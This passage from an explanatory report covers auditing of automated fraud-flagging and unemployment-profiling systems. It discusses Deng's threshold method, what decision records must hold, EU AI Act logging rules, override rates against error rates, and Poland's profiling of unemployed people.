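4. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate and add the allowance for change. The threshold passes if the total is within the acceptable rate.
5. Use the passing thresholds that automate the most cases. If none passes for an action, don't automate that action.
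6. If the approval and blocking thresholds overlap, keep automatic approval and turn automatic blocking off.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count audits of automated cases as part of their workload.

The test in step 4 is:

upper limit from audits + (allowed rise per day × average age in days) ≤ acceptable error rate

Suppose the acceptable error rate is 0.1%, and the deployer allows for a rise of 0.005 percentage points a day. If the evidence is ten days old on average, the allowance uses up half the limit, so the audit needs about 6,000 error-free cases instead of 3,000. If the evidence is 20 days old on average, the allowance uses up the whole limit, so no number of error-free cases is enough.

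Testing many thresholds also increases the number of audits needed, because one threshold might pass by luck. With 34 thresholds and an overall 5% risk of wrongly passing any of them, the first period would need about 7,700 error-free audits, even without allowing for change.

Deng proves that the allowance is unavoidable. Two banks could have exactly the same scores and audit results up to now, even though every payment the first approves today is honest and every payment the second approves is fraudulent. Today's outcomes haven't arrived, so any method that uses only the records must make the same decision for both banks. It can't guarantee a low error rate at both unless someone assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change. That limit can't be worked out from the records, so a manager has to choose it before looking at the audit errors.

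Deng tested the method on three main datasets: online purchases (IEEE-CIS), European card payments (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). Deng simulated the audits by revealing, after a delay, a random share of the outcomes already in the datasets. The tests therefore did not involve real auditors, who can make mistakes or run out of time.

| | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin |
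|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud among all transactions | 3.7% | 0.15% | 6.3% |
| Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Actual fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Automated, with no allowance for change | 84% | 67% | 81% |
| Seen by a person, including audits | 24% | 46% | 43% |
| Automated, if the allowed rise per period is 2.5% of the limit | 5% | 5% | 60% |

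A modest allowance for change nearly eliminated automation for purchases and card payments. The last row doesn't compare the two fairly, because the periods were days for purchases and hours for card payments. The method permitted automatic blocking only for Bitcoin. That result favours the stricter version of the second view, in which the machine may approve payments but never refuse them.

The caution limited how many cases could be automated. On card payments, thresholds that Deng set from earlier audits automated 89% of cases, and the fraud rate among approvals was still under 0.02%. But the protection can fail if a manager allows too little for rising risk. In simulations where risk was rising but the allowance was zero, the method approved an unsafe threshold up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most about 4% when the allowance was right.

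More auditing can reduce the total work for staff, but too much increases it. In separate runs on the online purchases, staff had to look at 27% of transactions when the bank audited 5%, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% cut this to 23%. Auditing 30% raised it to 38%, because the audits took up the time that automation had saved.

In a further test on synthetic bank-account applications, Deng expected the method to return every case to people under the largest allowance for change, but it still automated 99%. Only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have met the 2% limit. A deployer using this method should therefore compare its limit with the overall fraud rate before relying on a pass.

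### What a decision record must hold

An auditor can examine a past decision properly only if the deployer recorded enough at the time.

| What to record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data and model version | Whether the inputs were wrong, and which other cases the same fault affected |
| Score and threshold | Why the system flagged the case, and how close it was to the line |
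| What the reviewer saw | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| Decision and reason | Whether she overrode the system, and on what evidence |
| Time spent | Whether she could have read the file |
| Later outcome, and how the deployer learned it | Whether the decision was right, and whether the evidence came from a complaint or a random check |

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County saw some wrong scores. If the county had kept no record of those scores, the screeners' sensible decisions would have looked like disagreements with an accurate tool.

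The deployer also needs a record of why it allowed automation. In Deng's sample record for one day of online purchases, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 frauds. That put the upper limit on the fraud rate at 1.906%, just under the 2% allowed. Of the 2,777 purchases the system approved that day, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be fraudulent.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI systems. Some tools help detect later changes to records by computing a digital fingerprint from the data, code and settings. The fingerprint no longer matches if someone alters any of them. Fewer of the studies dealt with human oversight, and few tested their tools over a long period of real use. A deployer could easily keep excellent records of its model but almost no record of what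 its reviewers did.

The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their physical traits, the article also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It sets no such minimum for systems that flag fraud, so it does not expressly require a log of what a benefits reviewer saw or why she agreed with a flag.

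Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months can be too short. HMRC stopped opening Child Benefit enquiries at the end of October 2025, and 628 were still open the following April. If it had deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost some before it reached a decision. A fraud team should keep its records at least until the time for appeals has passed, though it has to weigh this against the privacy risk of storing them.

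### Override rates and error rates

Deployers often count overrides because this is easy. But an override rate, like an agreement rate, means little unless someone also knows how often the system is wrong. A random audit can measure that, and the two figures are related:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

Here *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *m* is the share of correct outputs that they override.

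The share of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected, *c*, therefore can't exceed the override rate divided by *e*. Even when the override rate equals the error rate, the auditor has to check which flags the reviewers overrode. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 flags, of which 300 are wrong, and each overrides 300:

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden | 300 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
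| Correct flags overridden | 0 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |

An audit that examined only overrides would find the 210 that the second reviewer got wrong, but not the 210 wrong flags she upheld. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how many errors people detect as well as how often they override the system. A target for overrides would be a bad idea, because staff could meet it by clearing people at random.

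### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Advisers rarely overrode the Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. They changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures reported in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar early figure of just under one in 100. Almost half of the advisers (49.3%) had changed a result at least once, so many knew how to but seldom did.

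Advisers had good reasons to leave the result alone. To change it, they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes or less, although the questionnaire had 24 questions, 16 of which the adviser had to fill in. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. Automation bias therefore needn't be the main reason they left the result alone.

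The low rate doesn't prove that advisers failed to correct mistakes, because no one had measured how many profiles were wrong. If 0.5% were wrong, advisers could have corrected them all. If 5% were wrong, they corrected at most 12% of them, and if 20% were wrong, at most 3%.

Advisers could also influence the result without overriding it, by the answers they entered. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" if a homeless client's main problem was the lack of an address. The software would have recorded that she agreed with the resulting profile. An auditor could have discovered such choices only by interviewing some of the clients again or sitting in on the interviews.

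Mistakes mattered because people in the third group, about a third of those profiled, were denied most of the help that job centres offered. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

### Who can see the records

The Polish case also illustrates how much an audit depends on access.

| Who examines the system | Access | What they found in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Its own records and staff | 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in daily work, and 80% wanted changes |
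| Campaigners and researchers | What officials publish, or a court makes them release | The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules after going to court |
| The public auditor | Files it has legal power to inspect | The Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination |

Internal auditors can see the most and act soonest, but they report to the organisation that chose the system. A deployer can also hire outside auditors, as Rotterdam did before it paused its fraud model. The EDPS checklist recommends regular internal audits and an independent audit that covers the people operating the system.

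Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that researchers without access may be unable to tell whether an agency used sound data or applied its statistics correctly. The ministry later gave researchers internal documents, which showed that officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. Checking individual profiles would not have revealed this, because the software could apply the formula perfectly every time.

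A public auditor doesn't need the deployer's goodwill, but it can examine only a few systems and often arrives after the harm. Its findings may not be enough to stop a system. Poland's government decided to scrap a profiling tool only after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data the tool could use.

Even with full access, auditors can't examine outcomes that nobody recorded. The National Audit Office could calculate how often HMRC's Child Benefit matches were wrong because HMRC had followed up the people it flagged. To estimate how many ineligible claimants the matching missed, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the parents it never flagged.
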